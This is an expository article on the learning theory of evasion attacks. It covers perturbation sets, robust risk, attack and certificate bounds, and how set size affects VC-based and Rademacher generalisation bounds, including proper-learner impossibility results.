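# Evasion attacks within bounded perturbation sets, and how the size of the set affects generalisation bounds

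## Test-time attacks, admissible changes and the worst-case loss

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier, without changing the classifier itself, so that the input gets the wrong label. In the classic example, a spam filter has learned from sorted mail that certain words point to spam, and a spammer misspells those words or pads the message with words common in honest mail. The recipient still sees an advertisement. With images, the change can be too faint to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added small, carefully computed patterns to photographs and got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label them all "ostrich". Random noise does far less harm, so testing on noisy images would not have revealed the weakness.

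Evasion differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, for instance by planting messages in the mail from which the filter learns. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish the two by what the attacker can influence, which is both training and test data in poisoning but only test data in evasion. Under evasion the training sample is therefore clean, consisting of m independent draws from the distribution that produces the test inputs before the attacker alters them. The usual tools of learning theory still apply to this sample, and the difficulty is determining how much it can guarantee about the altered inputs.

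### From spam filters to image classifiers

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game. Each change to a feature of a message carries a penalty, and the spammer gains a fixed amount when a spam message passes as legitimate. A rational spammer looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets the message through, and makes them if that penalty is less than the gain. Finding this set is NP-hard when the filter is naive Bayes, which adds up one score per feature. No known efficient method solves every case, but dynamic programming quickly solves a version with rounded scores.

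Two years later, in *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) limited the number of changes instead of penalising each one. Up to K features of an input may be missing at test time, for example because camera pixels fail or words that once indicated spam fall out of use. Their classifier is trained on the K deletions that most increase its loss on each example, so the training objective already includes a maximum over a set of admissible changes.

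Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, gave the attack a general form. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and searches within a maximum distance of it for the point that the classifier scores as least malicious. Using gradient descent, they evaded detectors of malware in PDF files, including neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible). Szegedy and colleagues independently looked for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted label, a problem they could solve only approximately for a deep network. Research grew very fast afterwards, and Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field from 2014.

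### The perturbation set and the robust loss

Let x be an input, y its true label and h a classifier. A perturbation map assigns to each x a perturbation set U(x), the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. U(x) normally contains x, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. For images, the usual choice of U(x) is a ball, the set of all inputs within distance r of x in some norm. In the maximum norm, ℓ∞, this means each pixel value can change by up to r.

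Perturbation sets need not be balls. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker who disguises a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove any. A spammer may have a finite list of edits that leave the message readable; k is then the largest number of admissible versions of any one input.

An attack on the example (x, y) succeeds if h gives some z in U(x) a label other than y. The robust loss records whether such a z exists:

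robust loss of h at (x, y) = sup over z in U(x) of 1{h(z) ≠ y}

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and "sup" is the supremum, or least upper bound. The ordinary loss takes only the values 0 and 1, so the supremum is 1 exactly when at least one successful z exists, and additional successful z do not increase it. The loss uses the label of the original input, which assumes that no admissible change alters what the input really is. Some definitions of success omit this assumption.

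Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, build the learning problem on this loss. The robust risk of h is its expected robust loss on new data:

R(h; U) = E over (x, y) of the robust loss of h at (x, y)

This is the probability that the classifier mislabels some admissible version of a fresh example. The average of the same loss over the training sample is the empirical robust risk, and the robust generalisation gap is the robust risk minus that average. Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) chooses a classifier with the lowest empirical robust risk from a given class. Adversarial training, the most successful practical defence for neural networks, approximates RERM by searching for a damaging z near each training input and adjusting the network to label that z correctly. If U(x) contains only x, all of these reduce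 to their ordinary counterparts.

### A threshold on the unit interval

Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with true label 1 if x is at least 0.5 and label 0 otherwise. The attacker may move x by up to r in either direction. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but the attacker can push any x within r of 0.5 across the threshold. Those inputs fill an interval of width 2r, so the robust risk is 2r, or 10% at r = 0.05 and 20% at r = 0.10.

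On five sample points the calculation looks like this:

| x | True label | U(x) at r = 0.05 | Robust loss | U(x) at r = 0.10 | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.43 to 0.53 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.56 | 1 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0 | 0.46 to 0.66 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0 |
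| Average | | | 20% | | 60% |

So the sample overstates the robust risk at both radii, by 10 and by 40 percentage points.

If r is at most 0.25, every classifier here has a robust risk of at least 2r. Any x less than 2r to the left of 0.5 can be paired with x + 2r, which lies to the right of 0.5. The two points have different labels, but both perturbation sets contain the midpoint x + r, so whatever label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of them. At least one point in every pair is therefore an error. The pairs cover a total width of 4r, so the errors cover at least 2r.

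Every threshold within r of 0.5 has the same robust risk, 2r. A threshold farther away, at distance s from 0.5, has robust risk r + s, up to a maximum of 0.5. This is why RERM can return a poor threshold on the five points. At r = 0.05 the perturbation sets around 0.48 and 0.56 overlap, so every threshold fails on at least one of the two. Thresholds at 0.50 and 0.80 each fail on only one point (0.48 and 0.56 respectively), so RERM may return either. The threshold at 0.80 has an empirical robust risk of 20% and a robust risk of 35%, a generalisation gap of 15 percentage points.

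### Robust risk cannot fall when the set grows

Suppose the attacker gains options, so that a new set V(x) contains U(x) for every x. If a classifier h mislabels some z in U(x), then z is also in V(x), so the robust loss on the example (x, y) is 1 under both sets. The loss under V is therefore never smaller than the loss under U. Averaging gives R(h; U) ≤ R(h; V) for every h, and the same inequality for the empirical robust risk on any sample.

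The lowest robust risk in a class cannot fall either. For every h in the class, the lowest risk under U is at most R(h; U), which is at most R(h; V). The lowest risk under U is therefore at most the infimum of R(h; V) over the class, which is the lowest risk under V. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, prove both statements in their first lemma, then take up the harder question of how many more training examples learning requires when there is an attacker.

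The ranking of two classifiers by risk can change as the perturbation set grows, because their risks may rise at different rates. The model with better accuracy on clean data may therefore do worse under attack, which is why Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength.

The generalisation gap need not rise with r, because it is the difference between two quantities that both rise. For the threshold at 0.5 and the five points in the table, the gap is zero at r = 0, minus 10 percentage points at r = 0.05 and minus 40 percentage points at r = 0.10. It is zero again at r = 0.5, because the attacker can then cause an error on every point, whether or not it is in the sample.

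### Attacks bound the supremum from below, certificates from above

In the threshold example, checking the two ends of the interval is enough to compute the robust loss. For a network with thousands of input coordinates, checking every point in U(x) is infeasible, so an attack algorithm tries only some of them. If it finds a z that the network mislabels, the robust loss is 1, but the loss may still be 1 if it finds none. An attack's success rate on a set of examples can therefore understate the average robust loss on them but never overstate it. Biggio and colleagues noted that their gradient descent could stop at a local minimum where the detector still recognises the malicious file.

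A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change up to a stated size alters the classifier's label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains a way to get one with little computation. Suppose the classifier's score changes by at most L per unit of movement in the input (L is a Lipschitz constant), and the score at x is a distance M from the value at which the label flips. Then no change smaller than M/L can flip the label. Overestimating L leaves the certificate valid but shrinks the radius it covers. Counting every input that is misclassified or has no certificate as a failure gives an upper bound on the robust loss.

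For the threshold at 0.5 with r = 0.05, the robust risk is 10%. An attack that only pushes inputs to the right misses the failures above 0.5, so it gives a lower bound of 5%. The score x − 0.5 has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. If a verifier has established only that L is at most 1.6, it can certify inputs at least 0.08 from the boundary. This leaves 16% of inputs uncertified, which gives an upper bound of 16%.

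For neural networks, the two bounds can be far apart. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, report an example on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which a network's robust accuracy (one minus the robust risk) was at most 48%. A computationally demanding verifier certified 22% of the inputs. Running a less demanding verifier first, and the demanding one only on the remaining inputs, raised the share to 36% for the same network, partly because the demanding method often failed to converge. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 36% and 48%.

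Errors in the attack can be larger still. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran 102 attacks against nine networks and scored each attack by how close it came to the best result from all of them combined. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the popular gradient attack APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A model tested with the weaker version would have seemed much more robust than it was.

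Adversarial training has the same weakness. Its inner search is approximate, so it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues observe. Reducing that bound does not guarantee that the loss itself falls.

### Risk, computation and data

The size of the perturbation set can affect the best achievable risk, the difficulty of computing the supremum, and the gap between training and test loss. Changing the size need not affect all three in the same way.

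The best achievable risk is a property of the distribution and the set. In the threshold example it goes from zero without an attacker to 2r with one, and no amount of data brings it down. (For some known distributions one can calculate it exactly.)

How hard the worst-case loss is to compute depends on the shape of the set and the kind of classifier at least as much as on the set's size. Globerson and Roweis let their attacker delete 50 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, which allows more than 10^79 different deletions. The worst one is still easy to find for a linear classifier, because the attacker can rank the pixels by how much each contributes to the correct answer and delete the top 50. But Brau and colleagues report that for networks built from the common ReLU activation, deciding exactly whether a ball around x contains a mislabelled point is NP-complete.

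Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, found a case in which the larger perturbation set is easier to check. They study classifiers that add up the scores of many decision trees, for which exact checking against norm balls is NP-hard in general. When they restrict the trees so that the attacker can exploit each feature in at most one tree, checking against a maximum-norm ball takes polynomial time, but checking against a Euclidean ball remains NP-hard, even though the maximum-norm ball of the same radius contains the Euclidean one.

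The standard measure of how much data robust learning requires is sample complexity, the smallest number m of training examples with which some learner, whatever the distribution, comes within ε of the lowest robust risk in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The realisable setting assumes that some classifier in the class has robust risk zero, and the agnostic setting drops this assumption.

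The threshold example shows that a larger set can reduce the amount of data needed, at least for one distribution and one learner. Take the learner that puts its threshold at the smallest training input with label 1, and set ε = δ = 0.05. Without an attacker, its error exceeds 0.05 only if no training input falls between 0.50 and 0.55. The probability of this is 0.95^m, which drops below 0.05 at m = 59. Now let the attacker move inputs by up to 0.05. The best achievable risk rises from zero to 10%, and every threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 achieves it, so the excess robust risk exceeds 0.05 only if the learned threshold lies above 0.60. The probability of this is 0.9^m, so 29 examples are enough, about half as many as without the attacker.

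### VC dimension, Sauer–Shelah and Rademacher complexity

A guarantee that covers every distribution needs a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension d (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds with label 1 on the right have d = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but cannot label two points 1, 0 from left to right. Intervals with label 1 inside have d = 2 because they can label two points in all four ways, but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1.

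The Sauer–Shelah lemma turns this number into a count. On N points, with N at least d, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d) ≤ (eN/d)^d

different labellings, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of N. On ten points there are 1,024 conceivable labellings. Thresholds produce 11 of them and intervals 56; the simpler expression on the right gives about 27 and 185. For fixed d the count grows only as a power of N, while the number of conceivable labellings doubles with every added point. A class with few labellings at its disposal has few chances to fit a sample by luck.

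Under attack, the functions to count are the robust losses. The robust loss class contains one function for each classifier h, namely the one that takes (x, y) to the robust loss of h there. If this class has a finite VC dimension v, then RERM works with a number of examples that depends on v. Cullina and colleagues prove an upper bound for the agnostic setting of

m ≤ C · (v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

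with a universal constant C. For thresholds v equals 1 at every radius. As the threshold moves from left to right, the robust loss on any one example switches at most once (at x − r for label 1, at x + r for label 0). Two examples thus have at most two switching points and show at most three of the four possible patterns. The radius never enters the bound. This is not true of every class, and Cullina and colleagues construct cases in which v is arbitrarily larger or smaller than d.

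Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on an actual sample. Assign each of the m examples a random sign s_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and choose the function f in the class whose values correlate best with the signs. The complexity is the average result per example:

(1/m) · E over the signs of sup over f of (s_1 f(x_1, y_1) + … + s_m f(x_m, y_m))

The Rademacher complexity of a class of robust losses is called adversarial Rademacher complexity. It is zero if the class can produce only one pattern of losses on the sample and 1/2 if it can produce every pattern.

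For the two points 0.48 and 0.56 from the table, thresholds can produce the loss patterns (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) without an attacker. The largest sums for the four possible pairs of signs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average to 3/4, or 3/8 per example. At r = 0.05 the patterns are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the largest sums are 2, 1, 1 and −1, and the complexity is again 3/8. At r = 1, with thresholds between 0 and 1, the attacker always succeeds, so only the pattern (1, 1) remains. The complexity is then zero because every classifier has the same loss on every point, so choosing between them cannot cause overfitting.

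Cullina and colleagues use a textbook theorem to convert this quantity into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk of the RERM classifier exceeds the lowest in the class by at most twice the adversarial Rademacher complexity plus the square root of 32 log(4/δ)/m. For δ = 0.05 and m = 100 examples, the square root alone is 1.18. No risk exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it is correct but rules nothing out. With 10,000 examples, the same term is 0.12.

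An upper bound on sample complexity is tight if a matching lower bound shows that no learner can succeed with substantially fewer examples. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves upper bounds for every perturbation map, of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. Both are tight up to constant factors because they cover the map U(x) = {x}, which gives ordinary learning, and ordinary learning already needs that many examples.

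For sets with at most k admissible versions of each input, an earlier upper bound on sample complexity in the realisable setting grew roughly as d log(k)/ε. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced it to d/ε, which does not depend on k. The earlier bound was for a single run of RERM, while the new one is for an improper learner, which may output a classifier from outside the given class. The log k factor is therefore unnecessary in a bound on how much data the problem requires, but RERM may still need it.

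## A finite list of admissible edits

Suppose a spammer has 20 optional edits, such as misspelling a particular word or adding a line of innocent text, and can combine them freely. Each message then has 2^20 admissible versions, so k is just over a million. A proof by counting labellings shows that the training sample RERM needs grows at most with the logarithm of k, which in base 2 is 20, the number of optional edits.

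### Why the dependence is logarithmic

Take a class of VC dimension d and a sample of m labelled inputs.

1. Each input has at most k versions, so the sample has at most mk versions in total.
2. A classifier's labels on these versions determine its robust loss on every example. Two classifiers that agree on all the versions therefore have the same pattern of losses.
3. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class labels mk points in at most (emk/d)^d ways (if mk is at least d), so it produces at most that many loss patterns.
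4. If the robust loss class shatters the sample, meaning that it produces every pattern of zeros and ones, there are 2^m patterns.

Shattering therefore requires 2^m ≤ (emk/d)^d, or

m ≤ d · log2(emk/d)

The condition has m on both sides, but on the right it is inside a logarithm. Setting t = m/d gives t ≤ log2 k + log2 e + log2 t. Since log2 t is at most t/2 + 0.09, t ≤ 2 log2 k + 3.1. The VC dimension of the robust loss class is therefore at most d(2 log2 k + 3.1), which is O(d log k) for k of 2 or more.

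Attias (2024), in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, states this as a lemma and derives sample sizes for RERM. Up to constants, they are (d log(k) log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε in the realisable setting and (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

In the realisable setting, putting the count into a standard inequality gives numerical bounds. The probability that some classifier has no robust errors on the m training examples but a robust risk above ε is at most 2 · (2emk/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2). The count covers 2m examples because the proof compares the training sample with a second sample of the same size. The table gives the results for d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

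| Versions per input, k | Upper limit on the VC dimension of the robust loss class | Training examples sufficient for RERM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2,144 |
| 100 | 116 | 3,625 |
| 1,000,000 | 260 | 6,448 |

A list of a million versions therefore roughly triples the sufficient sample size. The limits are not exact, because at k = 1, with no attacker, the robust loss class has VC dimension 10, a third of the limit.

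Montasser and colleagues had already obtained a logarithmic bound in 2019, but for an improper learner. They showed that one can reconstruct its output from about d log(mk) of the training examples, and a classifier that depends on so few examples has little room to overfit. They left open whether RERM could also manage with a power of log k. The counting argument settles this, since it covers every classifier in the class at once. They also showed that proper learners sometimes need a factor of log k, whatever the VC dimension, so for RERM the logarithm cannot be removed in general. (Improper learners can do without it, as *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* proves.)

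If the class is finite, the sample bound does not depend on k, even for RERM, because a class of |H| classifiers has at most |H| different robust loss functions, however long the list of edits is. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough to keep every classifier's robust risk within ε of its empirical value. For 1,000 classifiers, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 530 examples for any k.

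### A game between learner and attacker

Research on finite lists began with a more ambitious learner, one that may choose among classifiers at random. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, describe the problem as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a probability distribution Q over the class, called a mixture, and labels each input with a classifier drawn from Q. The attacker knows Q and sees the input x, but does not know which classifier the draw will produce. The learner's loss on (x, y) is

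max over z in U(x) of the probability, for h drawn from Q, that h(z) ≠ y

The attacker may also randomise by drawing a version of each input from a distribution P. By the minimax theorem, the expected loss under optimal play is the same whether the learner or the attacker commits to a strategy first. This loss is called the value of the game.

For example, a spam message contains the words "prize", "loan" and "pills". The spammer can misspell one of them or leave the message alone, so k = 4. The class consists of three filters, each of which flags messages containing a different one of these words. Every filter misses one version of the message, so each has a robust loss of 1, and RERM cannot achieve a lower one. A learner who picks a filter at random fails with probability at most 1/3, whichever version arrives. No mixture does better, because a spammer who misspells a random word gets past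 each filter a third of the time, so the value of the game is 1/3.

If the learner knows the distribution and may use any function, a graph gives the value of the game. Feige and colleagues draw an edge between two inputs if they have different labels and share an admissible version z. The attacker can turn both into z, so any classifier errs on one of them. A set of edges with no input in common (a matching) therefore forces at least one error per edge. The learner, in turn, can choose a set of inputs that touches every edge (a vertex cover), accept errors on those inputs and label all versions of the rest correctly. With each input weighted by its probability, the value of the game equals both the weight of the heaviest fractional matching and that of the lightest vertex cover. The pairing of x with x + 2r in the threshold example is a continuous version of such a matching. Longer lists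 can only add edges, so they can only raise the value.

When the learner has a limited class of classifiers and only a sample, Feige and colleagues solve the game on the sample by reweighting. Their algorithm uses an ordinary training routine, which takes a weighted list of labelled points and returns the classifier in the class with the lowest weighted error.

1. Give every version of every training input a weight of 1.
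2. For each input separately, divide the weights by their sum. The results are the attacker's current probabilities.
3. Run the training routine on all the versions, with these probabilities as weights and the original input's label on each version.
4. Multiply the step-1 weight of every version that the new classifier mislabels by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number, and return to step 2 with the updated weights.

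After T rounds, the learner's strategy is to pick one of the T classifiers uniformly at random, and the attacker's strategy is the average of the T sets of probabilities.

In the spam example with η = 0.5, all four versions start at 25% and the three filters tie. Suppose the routine returns the "prize" filter. The version with "prize" misspelt rises to 33% and the others fall to 22%, so the routine next returns one of the other two filters, say "loan". In the third round, the versions with "prize" and "loan" misspelt have 30% each and the version with "pills" misspelt has 20%, so the routine returns the "pills" filter. After three rounds the learner already has the optimal mixture.

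Feige and colleagues' theorem guarantees that both strategies are within ε of optimal after T ≥ 4m ln(k)/ε² rounds. With 1,000 training inputs, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 1.8 million rounds. If ε refers to the average error per example, their argument in fact gives a much smaller number. For each input, compare the errors on the version that the T classifiers mislabel most often with the expected errors under the attacker's changing probabilities. The difference, summed over the rounds, is at most ηT + ln(k)/η. Setting η to the square root of ln(k)/T makes this 2√(T ln k), or 2√(ln(k)/T) per round, which is at most ε once

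T ≥ 4 ln(k)/ε²

The number of rounds no longer depends on the number of training inputs. For ε = 0.1, it is 1,843 at k = 100 and 5,527 at k = 1,000,000.

Each round takes more computation as k grows, however, because the training routine has to process up to mk weighted points. For 1,000 inputs with a million versions each, that is a billion points per round. A long list can therefore seriously hinder computation even though it adds little to the amount of data required.

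### Sample sizes for mixtures

A mixture that is nearly optimal on the sample may do badly on new inputs. For a finite class, Feige and colleagues prove that the loss of every mixture is within ε of its average on the sample when m is at least log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴. The fourth power arises because the proof replaces each mixture with an average of about 1/ε² classifiers drawn from it. There are about |H|^(1/ε²) such averages, so the logarithm of their number contributes one factor of 1/ε². Estimating each average's loss to within ε contributes the other.

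The absence of k from the published formula deserves some caution, because the small average has to match the original mixture on all k versions of an input at once. The usual way to ensure this is a union bound over the versions, which would introduce a factor of order log k.

*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2019) extended the result to infinite classes of finite VC dimension and reduced 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², but added a factor of k log k. The final journal version, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022), replaces k log(k) · d with kd · log^(3/2+α)(kd), for any α > 0, which weakens the guarantee by a logarithmic factor. For d = 10 and k = 100, with natural logarithms and α close to zero, the expression rises from about 4,600 to about 18,000. These figures leave out an unspecified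 constant and the division by ε², so they are not sample sizes.

The table puts these results next to the logarithmic ones, all for the agnostic setting and up to constants.

| Source | Loss | Sufficient sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Feige and colleagues, 2015 | Mixture, finite class | log(\|H\|/δ)/ε⁴ |
| Attias and colleagues, 2019 | Mixture | (k log(k) · d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Attias and colleagues, 2022 | Mixture | (kd · log^(3/2+α)(kd) + log(1/δ))/ε² |
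| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | Zero or one, improper learner | (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε², with further logarithmic factors on the first term |
| Attias, 2024 | Zero or one, RERM | (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε² |

The bounds for mixtures depend on k itself, while the others depend only on its logarithm, because the proofs handle the k versions of each input differently. The proofs for mixtures put the versions in a fixed order, z_1 to z_k, and treat the errors at each position as a separate class of functions. They then bound the complexity of the maximum over positions as if the learner could choose a different mixture for each position, which is far more freedom than a learner with a single mixture has. The counting argument for single classifiers keeps the same classifier across all versions, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma then limits the labellings of the whole list together.

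If a mixture of classifiers errs with probability below 1/2 on every version of an input, then a majority vote of those classifiers is right on every version. Conversely, a vote that is right on every version shows only that the mixture's error is below 1/2. With the three spam filters, the vote is never wrong, because any misspelling disables only one filter, but the mixture's loss is 1/3. A sample size that is sufficient for a small mixture loss is therefore sufficient for a small voting loss too, but not the other way round.

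Attias shows how to adapt the method of Montasser and colleagues to mixtures, using about d log(k)/ε⁴ examples. Each classifier in the vote must now have an error near ε, rather than do somewhat better than chance, and training it takes about d/ε² examples instead of d. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors, this bound is smaller than kd/ε² only for lists of more than several hundred versions. The thesis leaves open whether d log(k)/ε² is achievable for mixtures.

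### Counting a ball of images as a list

Pixel values in a digital image are whole numbers, so a maximum-norm ball around an image is a finite list as well. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If the attacker can change each value by up to 8 grey levels in either direction, each has 17 options (fewer near black or white), which gives up to 17^3072 versions of the image. That number has 3,780 digits, but its base-2 logarithm is only about 12,557.

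In general, with D values per image and a radius of r grey levels,

log2 k = D · log2(2r + 1)

| Image | D | r = 1 | r = 8 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 1,243 | 3,205 | 3,955 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 4,869 | 12,557 | 15,496 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 238,581 | 615,278 | 759,323 |

The radius affects log2 k much less than the input dimension does. Doubling r from 8 to 16 increases log2 k by 23%, while moving from CIFAR-10 to the larger photographs multiplies it by 49.

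For CIFAR-10 at r = 8, the inequality used for the earlier sample sizes gives about 2.5 million training images, again with d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000, and a deep network's VC dimension is far above 10. The mixture bounds contain k itself, so they are too large to be useful here. The reweighting algorithm is also impractical because it would have to store a weight for each of the 17^3072 versions.

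The list is much shorter if the attacker can change only some of the pixels. Deleting 50 pixels from a digit image, as in Globerson and Roweis, gives a log2 k of about 264, compared with 3,205 for the ball with r = 8 on images of the same size.

For balls, the count can greatly overstate how much data learning requires, because it ignores how close together the versions are. Suppose the classifiers are thresholds on the whole numbers and an attacker can move an input by up to 8, so that k = 17. Thresholds label N points in at most N + 1 ways, so shattering m examples requires 2^m ≤ 17m + 1, which holds only for m up to 6. The actual VC dimension of the robust loss class is 1, as for thresholds on the unit interval.

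The count k also depends on how finely the image format divides the range from black to white. With 16 bits per value instead of 8, the same range has 257 times as many steps, so a radius of 8 old grey levels becomes 2,056 new ones. For a CIFAR-sized image, log2 k rises from 12,557 to about 36,900, although the attacker can make no greater visible change. With real-valued pixels, k is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee unless one replaces the ball with finitely many points that cover it.

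## Infinite perturbation sets and the failure of learners confined to the class

The O(d log k) bound gives no guarantee for infinite perturbation sets, such as balls of real-valued inputs. RERM can still succeed, as it does for thresholds on the unit interval, which have VC dimension 1. But Montasser and colleagues (2019) constructed another class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner, including RERM, fails. The same paper gives an improper learner that succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map.

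### Eight classifiers on three inputs

Suppose three inputs x_1, x_2 and x_3 all have true label 1, and their balls U(x_1), U(x_2) and U(x_3) do not overlap. For each of the eight subsets of these inputs, the construction has one classifier that fails under attack on exactly the inputs in that subset. This classifier gives label 0 to one point in the ball around each input in the subset, and label 1 to everything else. Each point labelled 0 is different from the input itself and from every point that another classifier labels 0.

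In the table, a_1 to a_4 are points in U(x_1), b_1 to b_4 are in U(x_2), and c_1 to c_4 are in U(x_3).

| Classifier | Points with label 0 | Robust loss on x_1, x_2, x_3 |
|---|---|---|
| h_000 | none | 0, 0, 0 |
| h_100 | a_1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| h_010 | b_1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| h_001 | c_1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| h_110 | a_2, b_2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| h_101 | a_3, c_2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| h_011 | b_3, c_3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| h_111 | a_4, b_4, c_4 | 1, 1, 1 |

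The last column contains all eight patterns, so the robust loss class shatters the three inputs. Its VC dimension is exactly 3, since eight classifiers cannot produce more than eight patterns.

The class itself has VC dimension 1. It can give a_1 either label, but it cannot label any two points in all four ways:

- If no classifier gives one of the points label 0, that point always has label 1.
- If the same classifier gives both points label 0, as with a_2 and b_2, their labels are always equal.
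- If different classifiers do so, as with a_1 and a_2, the two points never have label 0 together.

For m inputs, the same method uses 2^m classifiers and needs 2^(m−1) fresh points in each ball. With a finite list of k versions of each input, it works for at most m = 1 + log2(k − 1) inputs, or 20 for a million versions, so the logarithmic growth in the earlier bound does occur. With an infinite set, it works for any m, so the VC dimension of the robust loss class can exceed that of the class itself by any amount. This holds for any positive radius, because even a ball of radius 0.001 contains infinitely many points.

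### Why every proper learner fails

A robust loss class with a large VC dimension does not by itself make RERM fail. In the table, all true labels are 1, so a learner could always return h_000 and never fail. Montasser and colleagues remove classifiers like h_000 by keeping only those that fail on a fixed number of inputs.

Suppose the class for three inputs contains only h_100, h_010 and h_001, and new examples come from just two of the inputs, with equal probability. The learner does not know which two. The class contains a perfect classifier, the one that fails on the missing input. After one training example, say x_1, the learner can rule out h_100, but the missing input is equally likely to be x_2 or x_3. A wrong guess fails on half of new examples, so the average robust risk is 1/4.

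The general proof uses 3m inputs, the classifiers that fail on exactly m of them, and a uniform distribution over 2m of the inputs, chosen at random.

1. A sample of m examples shows the learner at most m different inputs.
2. Each unseen input then belongs to the distribution with probability at least 1/2.
3. Any classifier the learner returns fails on m inputs. On average at least m/2 of them belong to the distribution, even if the learner has seen none of them.
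4. The average robust risk is therefore at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4.

This is an average over the choice of distribution, so for every learner there is at least one distribution on which its expected robust risk is 1/4 or more. Since no risk exceeds 1, the risk on that distribution must be above 1/8 with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8)/(1 − 1/8) = 1/7. Those are the figures in the published result. (In this construction the risk cannot exceed 1/2, which raises the probability from 1/7 to 1/3.)

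So far the class depends on m, and a much larger sample would reveal all 2m inputs. Montasser and colleagues build a single class that works for every sample size by placing one copy of the construction for each m = 1, 2, 3, … in a separate region of space. Each classifier also gives label 0 to the original inputs of all the other copies, so a learner gains nothing by choosing a classifier from the wrong copy. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but they prove that no proper learner can robustly learn it, even in the realisable setting and with unlimited data.

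RERM succeeds on any one of these distributions once it has seen all the inputs. But no sample size is enough for all of them, because a larger sample still leaves other distributions on which RERM fails.

RERM is a proper learner, so the theorem rules out any guarantee for it that depends only on the class's VC dimension. The theorem also rules out such guarantees for methods that minimise a smoother substitute for the robust loss, as long as they output a member of the class. In the construction, RERM finds a classifier with no robust errors on the training sample, so its generalisation gap equals its robust risk, which is at least 1/4 on average. Testing on clean data would not reveal this failure, because every classifier in the relevant copy labels all the unaltered inputs correctly.

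### Boosting and compression

A majority vote solves the three-input problem, as it did for the three spam filters. At most one of the three remaining classifiers errs at any point, so the vote has zero robust risk without any training data.

Montasser and colleagues' improper learner constructs such votes for any class of finite VC dimension. In the realisable setting it works as follows.

1. Run RERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is proportional to d. This gives a finite collection of classifiers.
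2. Consider all admissible versions of the training inputs, with the labels of the originals. Wherever the classifiers in the collection cannot tell versions with the same label apart, keep only one of them as a representative.
3. Give all representatives equal weight. Choose a classifier from the collection whose weighted error is below 1/3, shift weight towards the representatives that it mislabels, and repeat.
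4. From the classifiers chosen in step 3, select a small number whose majority vote is still right on every representative, and output that vote.

Step 2 turns the infinite sets into a finite one. The number of representatives that remain depends on the dual VC dimension d*, the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class that gives every possible pattern of labels as the input point varies. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, applied with the roles of points and classifiers swapped, shows that N classifiers can divide the points by their labels into at most (eN/d*)^d* groups. Since N is of order m^d, the number of representatives is at most of order m^(d·d*), whatever the radius.

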